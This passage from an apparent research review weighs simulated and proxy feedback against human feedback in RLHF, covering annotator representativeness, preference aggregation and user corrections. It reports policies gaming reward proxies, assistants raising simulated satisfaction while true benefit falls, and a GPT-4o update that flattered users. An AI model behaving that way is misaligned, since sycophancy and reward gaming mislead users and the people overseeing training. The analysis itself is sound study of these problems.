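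The AlpacaFarm team chose a 25% noise rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimisation, so the simulator's agreement with people about overoptimisation partly results from that choice. Noise isn't necessary for overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent labels, perhaps because their proxy models were smaller than AlpacaFarm's.

Random reversals are also a crude model of human inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that the resulting inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts, whereas removing random noise should produce no consistent shift.

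Simulating particular people is harder. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's past judgements and asked them to predict that person's next ones. Average accuracy was 48% on harmlessness and 51% on helpfulness, where guessing would score 33%. Without the examples, it was 45% and 50%. A pool of models can therefore disagree about as much as a group of people does, even if none of the models resembles any particular person.

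Simulated feedback that ranks training methods correctly can still produce a weak model. When people judged policies trained with PPO, the one trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons with Davinci003, the one trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on the pool won 43%, slightly less than the starting model's 44%. A developer building a product would have done better with the GPT-4 prompt than with the pool, even though the prompt misled researchers about which method was best. Training settings also didn't carry over reliably between simulated and human labels. The team settled on a KL penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

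### A tenfold saving in simulated labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference between methods. The Google DeepMind team asked how many comparisons RLHF needs if the algorithm chooses which pairs to have labelled. Their simulator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores two responses, then picks one at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores.

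The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the baseline method, offline RLHF, the simulator labels responses from the starting model, and all the labels are in hand before the policy's training begins. The new algorithm instead repeats a short cycle:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts which response in each possible pair would win. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair on which the networks disagree most.
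3. The simulator chooses a winner in each selected pair.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy.

One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The networks' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would give the reward model almost no new information. The team also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance seen in earlier online methods.

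With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The team also projects a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, meaning that offline RLHF would need a billion to do as well. This projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to each method. A billion labels is 5,000 times the number used in the largest offline run, so small errors in b matter a great deal. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, it reaches 1,000-fold at a million labels only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If b were 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

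The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. But if people split evenly on one prompt in five regardless of what the policy writes, the win rate can't exceed 90%. Both the measured tenfold gain and the forecast 1,000-fold gain concern simulated choices.

### What should carry over to people

Methods compared using simulated people would probably rank in the same order if real people gave the labels. Fresh responses seem to help whether people or models label them, and a label is more useful when the reward model can't already predict it. In a different setting, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained the same reward-learning method on simulated and human ratings of an agent's behaviour. The results differed only slightly, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviour that the simulator scored alike.

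The size of the gain is less likely to carry over to people. The learner's reward model is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which the simulator's choices follow exactly, so more labels keep bringing the learner closer to the simulator's true scores. If people's preferences are cyclic, or depend on which other response they see, no set of scores fits them perfectly, and further labels would stop helping sooner.

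Real labels also come in clusters, with several from each rater. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used a simulator trained on Anthropic's open preference data. When the simulator labeled the same pair twice, the two labels matched only about 62% of the time. The paper interprets this as disagreement within a pool of raters, since one person would rarely contradict themselves. But the simulator draws each choice independently, as if a new rater had judged every pair. A real rater who dislikes bulleted lists dislikes them in every pair, so 64 labels from four people give the learner less information about the whole pool than 64 labels from 64 people.

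The algorithm may also select pairs that people find difficult. In one of the team's examples, the selected responses gave the same reason for a 1933 executive order on gold but supported it with different explanations. A person has to read both explanations closely, and may do so less carefully after an hour of similar work. The simulator's reliability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't decline over a shift. Counting labels therefore leaves out some of the effort people would need to label the selected pairs.

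The number of labels also affects how long a study with human raters would take. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds and a million take 15,625, and each round has to finish before the next can start. If people needed an hour per round, the smaller run would last 13 days and the larger one 21 months, working day and night. Over 21 months, raters would gain experience and their expectations of chatbots would probably change, while the simulator's preferences would stay fixed.

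Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over because the simulator is much larger than the policy, so its choices are more complex than the policy can represent. A larger simulator does make the test harder, but it doesn't make the choices more human, since it still reduces each response to a single score.

### Errors that every model in an experiment shares

In the Google DeepMind experiment, the same simulator supplied the labels and calculated the final win rates. If it scores confident answers too highly, an algorithm that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn to sound confident faster, and its win rate will rise even if its answers are no better.

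Suppose a researcher compares two methods using a proxy, a gold model and a final evaluator that all come from one base model. Each adds 0.8 points for every unit of confidence in a response, but people care only about quality.

| Policy | Quality | Confidence | Score from all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
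| Method B, trained longer | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator's scores imply that method B is preferred to method A 60% of the time, while people prefer it 40% of the time. Longer training makes method B worse, but the gold score rises, so the researcher sees no overoptimisation. The proxy agrees perfectly with the gold model, and more labels or another evaluator from the same family wouldn't reveal the problem. If both methods had raised confidence equally, the bias would have cancelled out and the ranking would have been correct. A shared error therefore distorts the ranking most when one method exploits it more than the other.

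Gold-model experiments are open to this problem to different degrees. The gold model is right by definition within such an experiment, so Gao and colleagues' curves are sound measurements of what happens when one learned model imitates another. Applying the curves to people requires assuming that proxies differ from people in roughly the way they differ from the gold model. Raychev and colleagues, whose gold model and judges are all Qwen3 models, limit their conclusions to that gold model's ratings. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses ArmoRM as the ground truth, although that reward model matched only about 61% of PPE's human votes. In that paper, a proxy that differed from ArmoRM because it was closer to people would count as less accurate.

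Machine translation offers direct evidence because its researchers have both automatic scores and human ratings. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that translation metrics and reward models do essentially the same job of scoring a model's output. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, had a model write 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese and used one metric, COMET, to choose among them. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, a gain that would normally mean people preferred the new translations more than 90% of the time. Scores on two metrics based on matching words or characters fell by about four points. On a later test set, COMET overrated translations chosen this way relative to human ratings.

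Switching to another evaluator helped less than researchers often assume. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, a different learned metric, COMET's scores were still distorted, though less so. The two metrics are strongly correlated, probably because they have similar training data and designs.

Agreement between two simulators can be misleading, because they may agree with each other more closely than either agrees with people. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots handle emotional conversations, used simulated users from two model families to rank chatbots. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on people's choices. People were more sensitive than the simulated users to how a chatbot positioned itself, such as speaking as an outside helper.

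Using people as the final judges removes errors that only the models share, but not errors that people share with the labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in the two will be correlated. A measure that doesn't depend on approval can help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the judgements of simulated customers. They calculated each customer's true benefit from whether the chosen product met the stated requirement and how much it cost. During training, simulated satisfaction rose while true benefit fell, and a satisfaction score alone would have hidden this decline.

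### What a validation study has to measure

The most direct test of a simulator is to train each method twice, once on simulated labels and once on human ones, and have both people and the simulator judge all the resulting policies. Comparing the four combinations of labels and judge shows whether a discrepancy comes from the labels or from the final judge. The people should not be those whose judgements trained the simulator. The study should also use several amounts of data and optimisation, because a simulator can rank two methods correctly early in training and wrongly later. If a method selects its own pairs, the study has to record how long people take to judge those pairs and how often they give the same answer when asked again.

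Dubois and colleagues came closest to this design. They compared methods under both kinds of labels, tracked where overoptimisation began, and had people judge some policies trained in simulation. Their evidence comes from 13 crowdworkers, one starting model and simple requests. Liang and colleagues followed their simulations with an online study, which confirmed the direction of one comparison. Participants made better choices with the method that had won in simulation and were more satisfied with it.

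*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the study could also measure how closely one group of people resembles another. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best model scored 76.0. The models were too cooperative, which made the assistant look more successful than it was with people, and they rated it too favourably. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, which weakens the argument that a larger simulator's results are more likely to hold for people.

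The choice of simulator can also affect the result as much as the method under test. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated customer changed the same assistant's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

Human validation needs many judgements to separate similar methods. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 comparisons for each policy in their test of reward models, and each policy's score was still uncertain by about 10 Arena points in either direction. This precision was enough to distinguish the best reward models from the worst, but not most models ranked next to each other.

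No person judged the policies in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which reports a tenfold saving in labels. A saving that large should be easier to detect than a smaller one. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, repeating the paper's main result with human labels would cost about $26,000 for the new algorithm and $260,000 for offline RLHF.

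## Whose preferences the proxy represents

A policy could satisfy a proxy perfectly and still please only the people whose judgements trained it. The fourth premise of the substitution argument is that these people can represent everyone the model's answers will affect. Whether they can depends on whom the dataset's makers asked, how training combines their judgements, and who uses the model. A project that recruits widely can still combine the judgements badly or deploy the model to people it never asked.

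### The people behind the labels

Outsiders know very little about most annotators of open datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people supplied HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Anthropic did not release who gave which label, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, older and younger annotators disagreed. Chatbot Arena's voters were self-selected visitors to the site. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so they represent people's preferences only as far as GPT-4 does. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists two further unknowns: whether paid annotators' labels match what users want, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

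Two newer datasets record who the annotators were.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | Not released | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Labels linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

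Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They matched samples from the UK and the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies to balance the other regions. Participants described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models, some about their values or controversial subjects. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". All participants spoke English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

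Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, but their ratings of whether it should reflect their own values were spread widely around the middle of the scale. The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who rated them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Part of this may be because groups asked about somewhat different topics, but people also disagreed about answers to nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

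To test what happens when one group chooses for everyone, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited the rest. When only men chose, the outcome was generally worse for everyone else. When only white participants chose, the average outcome for the whole population was better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown with three others chosen at random.

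### Answers that nobody offered

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help if none of the responses they choose between is what they want. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each participant chose among four answers to everyday requests, three of them edited to express different values. The two contrasts that mattered most were secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

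Dataset builders usually sample candidate answers independently. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets produced this way included a traditional answer. When the researchers instead asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

In a test of how this affects training, GPT-4o relabeled PRISM's responses as if every annotator wanted one particular kind of value. Policies fine-tuned on those labels barely changed, winning about half of their comparisons with the original model. Policies fine-tuned on deliberately varied responses won around 70% to 90%. GPT-4o both labeled the responses and judged the comparisons, so the exact rates may not hold for people. But the labeling rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the responses being labeled.

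Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment. They also balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but that doesn't guarantee a balance of opinions. The varied answers also reflect a language model's predictions of what people with different values would want to read.

### How training combines conflicting answers

Suppose the dataset's makers find exactly the right people and show them three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. Of these people, 51% rank A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A. A majority therefore prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C.

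If the dataset contains equal numbers of all three pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. They imply that 67% of people would choose B over A, when only 49% would. B scores highest because it always beats C, while A beats C only about half the time, and the model has to fit all three results on a single scale.

If the dataset consists almost entirely of comparisons between A and B, the fit follows the majority who prefer A to B and ranks A first. With the remaining comparisons split evenly, this happens once A–B pairs exceed about 92% of the total. The ranking changes because the dataset contains a different mix of pairs, even though people's preferences are the same.

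B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 49% rank A last. But the developer never decided between a compromise and a majority favourite. In real datasets, most prompts have only one pair of responses, so these conflicts arise across similar prompts, where they are harder to see.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the general result behind the first case. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. With hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating another. In the example, B averages 74.5%, A 51% and C 24.5%. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly, and a reward model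 that can give each response any score.

Borda count ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points, showing it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, yet 80% of the labels count against it. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are. Ordinary preference learning does recover it if people's benefits vary around the average in the same random way for every response, but they don't in the Pell Grant example.

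Under Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 49%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 51%. Anonymous volunteers who know how a leaderboard or proxy uses their votes have more reason to do this than paid annotators.

HH-RLHF contains a known hidden context, because some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data, and both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

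| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, learning a range of scores and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a probability for each of several scores a response might receive. Judging responses by the low end of that range penalises those on which the labels conflict. This method roughly halved the failures of the ordinary combined model but slightly reduced accuracy. It also gives most weight to whoever dislikes a response most, which makes sense for instructions that could hurt someone, but much less for a joke or a poem.

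### How much average benefit training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a trained policy can fall short of the policy that would be best for people on average. They assume that each person gives every response a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses response a over response b with probability

σ(s · (u(a) − u(b)))

where s measures how reliably people choose what they value more. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value its policy delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can learn any distribution over responses.

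If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with unlimited data. For s = 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can promise more than 39% of the best average value. For RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, the proven guarantee without a KL limit is the square of that fraction, about 16%. These are worst cases, and most populations would fare better.

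With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse, because its result then depends heavily on which responses the dataset compares. A small example, based on the one in the proof, has s = 5 and these values:

| Response | Value to 97% of people | Value to the other 3% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Suppose c appears about 150 times as often in the dataset as a or b, so nearly every comparison involves c. Response b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c and a wins 3.2%, so b gets a slightly higher score. Suppose too that the policy starts out writing a and b equally often and c practically never. The KL limit keeps the policy from learning to write c but lets it shift freely between a and b, so it learns to write b almost every time. People then get less than a sixth of the average value they would have gotten from a. They would choose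 a over b 71% of the time, but the dataset has almost no comparisons between the two.

Developers who reuse public data risk this kind of mismatch, because the data often contains responses that their own policy would rarely write. Enough new human comparisons between a and b would correct the ranking. Gölz and colleagues did not determine how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the starting policy, so there is no proof that on-policy comparisons remove the problem entirely.

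Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average, achieves the best possible guarantee regardless of which pairs the dataset contains. It needs predictions for pairs of responses, so a pairwise preference model suits it better than a reward model. The guarantee assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. If the 51% in the earlier example barely prefer A to B but choose A every time, Nash learning will pick A however much the other 49% dislike it.

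### What reward models favour in practice

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people's answers to opinion questions. For each question, Yang converted the models' scores for the possible answers into a probability distribution and measured how closely it matched the distribution of people's answers, with 1 being a perfect match. For PRISM's participants as a whole, the reward models ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

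How well a reward model matched a demographic group depended more on the model than on the group. But on US opinion surveys, the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This contrasts with the common finding that chatbots' opinions are closest to those of liberal, educated people.

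The measure can overstate how well a reward model represents people. A model that scored all answers equally would produce an even spread, which can resemble a divided public without reflecting anyone's views. If some groups' answers are more evenly spread than others', those groups will look better represented. The reward models are also old, and Yang collected most of the data in 2024.

Yang tested three ways to correct the balance by telling the reward model whose views to use, including adding a short description of a person or an instruction to answer as a member of a group. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most reward models matched the target group better without the added text.

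Bias can also affect the people who use the finished model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. It kept only prompts for which this should make no difference, such as a request for cooking instructions. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored identical responses under both versions. The score was higher under the white version in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%, with an average gap of about 0.24 points for both race and gender.

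By itself, that gap has no effect on training methods that compare responses to the same prompt, since it raises all their scores equally. A smaller effect does influence these methods, because the reward model gave responses extra points when it scored them under the version of the prompt they were written for. The increase was 0.09 points when the versions differed by race and 0.15 when they differed by gender. A policy can therefore score higher by tailoring its answers to a person's race or gender where neither is relevant.

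Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with this reward model and found that its answers became more helpful but also differed more between groups. Their best remedy was to score both groups' answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and penalise any difference. This slowed the growth of the bias without stopping it. The experiment doesn't show where the reward model's bias came from. It may have come from the annotators or from the pretrained model, which can pass on its own values.

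### One proxy for everyone, or many

If a single ranking can't satisfy everyone, developers could train a separate proxy for each user or group. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a shared proxy pushes the policy towards directness for everyone. A beginner and an expert can prefer different explanations and both be right about which is better for them. Developers can store a small set of adjustments for each user, or put the user's preferences in the prompt, instead of keeping a full model for each person.

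Gârbacea also gives arguments for a shared proxy. If each user's model behaves differently, regulators and researchers have a harder time auditing the models, and users can't count on equal treatment. A detailed profile of a user's beliefs and weaknesses could help a model manipulate them. A model that keeps confirming what a user already thinks could also narrow the range of views they see.

Flattery is a particular danger with a proxy trained on one user's preferences, whereas a shared proxy averages over people who don't hold that user's mistaken belief. Suppose a wide group of annotators picks the answer that endorses the mistake in 60% of comparisons, while the user picks it in 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the shared proxy learns a bonus of 0.4 points for agreement, and the personal one learns a bonus of 2.2.

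Gârbacea proposes limits on personalisation. Models could freely adapt their tone, length and level of detail, and adapt on value-laden subjects with safeguards, but factual accuracy and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone. This is a sensible starting point, though style and accuracy are hard to separate in training, as the side effects of Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty showed. Setting the limits also requires the kind of collective decision that personalisation was meant to avoid.

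A developer can also use machine labels for most comparisons and collect a small share of true labels, focusing on people whose preferences the machine predicts badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* with synthetic people, each defined by a written profile. A small language model predicted each person's choices, and three larger ones helped estimate where it was wrong. The algorithm then selected the comparisons where true labels would help most, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicted poorly and to a chosen priority group. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive quality between using only machine labels and using only true ones.

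The saving is large, but the method can miss people whose preferences all the models mispredict in the same way. If the small model and the larger ones all give a response a 95% chance of being someone's choice, the estimated error is about 0.05, so the algorithm is unlikely to ask that person. If the person prefers the other response, the actual error is 0.90. This seems most likely to affect groups that are rare in every model's training data. A developer could guard against it by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen questions.

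### What reuse adds to the problem

Collecting feedback live doesn't make the annotators representative. The roughly 40 contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers would have been just as narrow a group if they had judged every update. In the PRISM experiment, participants rated responses as they talked to the models, and choosing raters from one group still tended to leave the other groups worse off.

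Under-representation is harder to correct in a reused dataset. A developer collecting its own feedback can recruit older people if they are missing, but one using a downloaded dataset can at best give more weight to the people already in it. If a group supplied 10% of the labels but makes up 30% of the users, counting each of its labels three times, and everyone else's 0.78 times, restores the balance. Such weighting requires labels linked to the people who gave them, which PRISM and Community Alignment have and HH-RLHF lacks. It also makes a small group's quirks count for more, and it cannot represent people who were never asked.

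Pooling datasets also distorts the proxy, because each source influences it in proportion to the number of pairs it contributes. For example, OpenAI's models supplied two thirds of the labels behind Dong and colleagues' proxy, but nobody chose that share because it was fair. Many developers also train on the same few public collections, so a group missing from them can be poorly served by many models at once, with no better alternative to switch to.

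## What people supply that a fixed proxy does not

People who use a model can tell its developer more than which of two responses they prefer. This counts against the fifth premise of the substitution argument. That premise says that if a dataset's annotators represent the model's users well, asking them again would only produce more choices between pairs, which the proxy can already predict. More preference pairs of the old kind would supply none of the things in this table, though a newer dataset could supply some.

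| What people can add | What a newer dataset would need in order to supply it |
|---|---|
| Judgements on kinds of response that did not exist before | Responses from current models, collected again whenever the models or their uses change |
| Knowledge of their own purpose and circumstances | A record of both, which would still cover only the people in the dataset |
| Corrections in words | The text of what people said, as well as their choices |
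| Changes of mind | Later judgements from the same people |
| Refusal of the question | A way to reject both answers, and dataset builders who keep those rejections |

New uses often bring new kinds of response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A dataset from 2022 is of little use for predicting how people would judge that advice. Since data from 2025 could be more useful, the example is mainly an argument for fresh data.

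Changes of mind are harder to collect. A person may like a study plan when the model writes it and find two weeks later that it was unrealistic. The label records the first opinion, and a proxy trained on it will keep rewarding similar plans. A developer could ask the same people again later, but none of the open datasets described earlier was built around follow-ups.

Preference datasets are often designed in ways that lose annotators' refusals to choose. Anthropic's form made crowdworkers choose an answer even when both were bad, and Nvidia let annotators reject both but then deleted those pairs. Keeping the rejections would be easy, but the form would still have no option for an annotator who thinks that a chatbot shouldn't answer the question at all.

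### What a correction in words adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) provide the best evidence on corrections in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, to improve flawed answers with and without a user's feedback.

In one experiment, a model deliberately inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote feedback at three levels of detail. The other experiment used 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each revision with the feedback and decided whether the revision had fixed the problem.

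| What the revising model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors: nothing | 86% | 49% |
| Planted errors: that something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Planted errors: what is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| Planted errors: how to fix it | 96% | 81% |
| Real conversations: nothing | 70% | 26% |
| Real conversations: what the user said | 89% | 53% |

Telling the small model that something was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, helped it fix 10 percentage points more of the planted errors. Explaining how to fix them added 32 points. A preference label is closer to the thumbs-down, since it records which answer is better but not why.

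The results for real conversations are less certain. There, "fixed" meant that the revision addressed what the user had said, so the measure favoured revisions written with the user's words in view. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked the measure by hand, its agreement with human annotation (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The gains of 19 and 27 points are therefore rough estimates. The planted errors give firmer evidence that feedback in words helps, although that feedback was clearer than most users' complaints would be.

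The real conversations also show how much feedback depends on the person giving it. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. That correction is useful for this user but should not be applied to everyone who asks for pasta. A language model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to all users with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. The experiment used only the feedback classified as applying to all users. Most of the rest would be useful for personalising answers, but a shared proxy cannot account for a user's preference for vegan recipes unless the user states it.

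### Improvements that a judge misses

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two revisions without showing it the feedback. They looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so a good judge should always prefer that revision.

| Cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem | Judge preferred that revision |
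|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash revising | 55% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B revising | 81% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash revising | 34% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B revising | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so picking one of the three verdicts at random would score 33%. The judge was far more accurate when the planted error was the only difference between two answers, preferring the original to the corrupted version at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained more style changes, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues think influenced its verdicts.

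They also found that models are worse at judging problems they cannot solve. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the small model's successful revision in 88% of the cases where Gemini could fix the error without feedback, but in 72% of those where it had needed feedback. A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts would get a weaker training signal for the improvements that depend most on users.

It is uncertain how far this applies to proxies. The weak measure of success on real conversations also determined which cases counted, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the measure. It is also unclear whether people would have judged better. In a small trial, the comparison was very difficult for annotators because the answers were long and required expertise in many subjects. A stranger choosing between two revisions might also miss the problem that the original user knew about. The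 judge was a prompted model, so extending the result to proxies trained on preference pairs is an inference.

An earlier study does include a trained reward model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took conversations in which users had complained about an answer and had a stronger model write two replacements, one using the complaint and one written from scratch. The reward model preferred the replacement that used the complaint in 19% of cases when the complaint was left out of its input, and in 48% when it was included. Nobody established which replacement was better, so the 19% is not an error rate. A developer can include such feedback in a proxy's input, but only after someone has given it.

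Liu and colleagues also trained models on answers that used the complaints. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that such feedback is noisy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame how earlier studies judged the results. Both explanations could be partly right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions, so it is still unclear whether training on the feedback would produce similar gains.

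### Answers that win votes

Language models are also poor at judging what earns votes from real readers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models to write an answer for each level.

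When aiming for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, explicit reasoning was associated with slightly lower engagement, while emotional appeal and memorable wording were associated with higher engagement. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other machine-written answers with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation with the engagement of real answers was −0.07. Four prompted judges did little better, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

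This doesn't show that the models predict people's preferences poorly. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it. Ranking answers only against others to the same question partly corrects for this. When 100 people compared machine-written answers with real ones, they preferred the machine-written ones 60% of the time, even though they nearly always thought the real ones looked more human. The same person might upvote a funny story while browsing but choose a careful explanation when asked to compare two answers.

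The gap also does not prove that developers need people during training. A simple predictor trained on the real answers reached a correlation of 0.36, so a model can learn some of what the prompted judges missed from stored votes. The study is better evidence against using a general language model to estimate popularity than against using a proxy trained on human data.

### When live feedback misleads

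Live feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

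People had several chances to catch the problem. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and good results on automated tests. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

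The episode partly supports using a fixed proxy, because a reward signal that doesn't follow users' momentary approval can protect them from flattery, provided it hasn't learned the same bias from its own data. It also shows that the kind of human judgement matters. The ratings rewarded answers that pleased people immediately, while testers who spent longer with the model noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings or the automated tests. A developer who had replaced all these people with a proxy would have lost the testers' warning along with the ratings.

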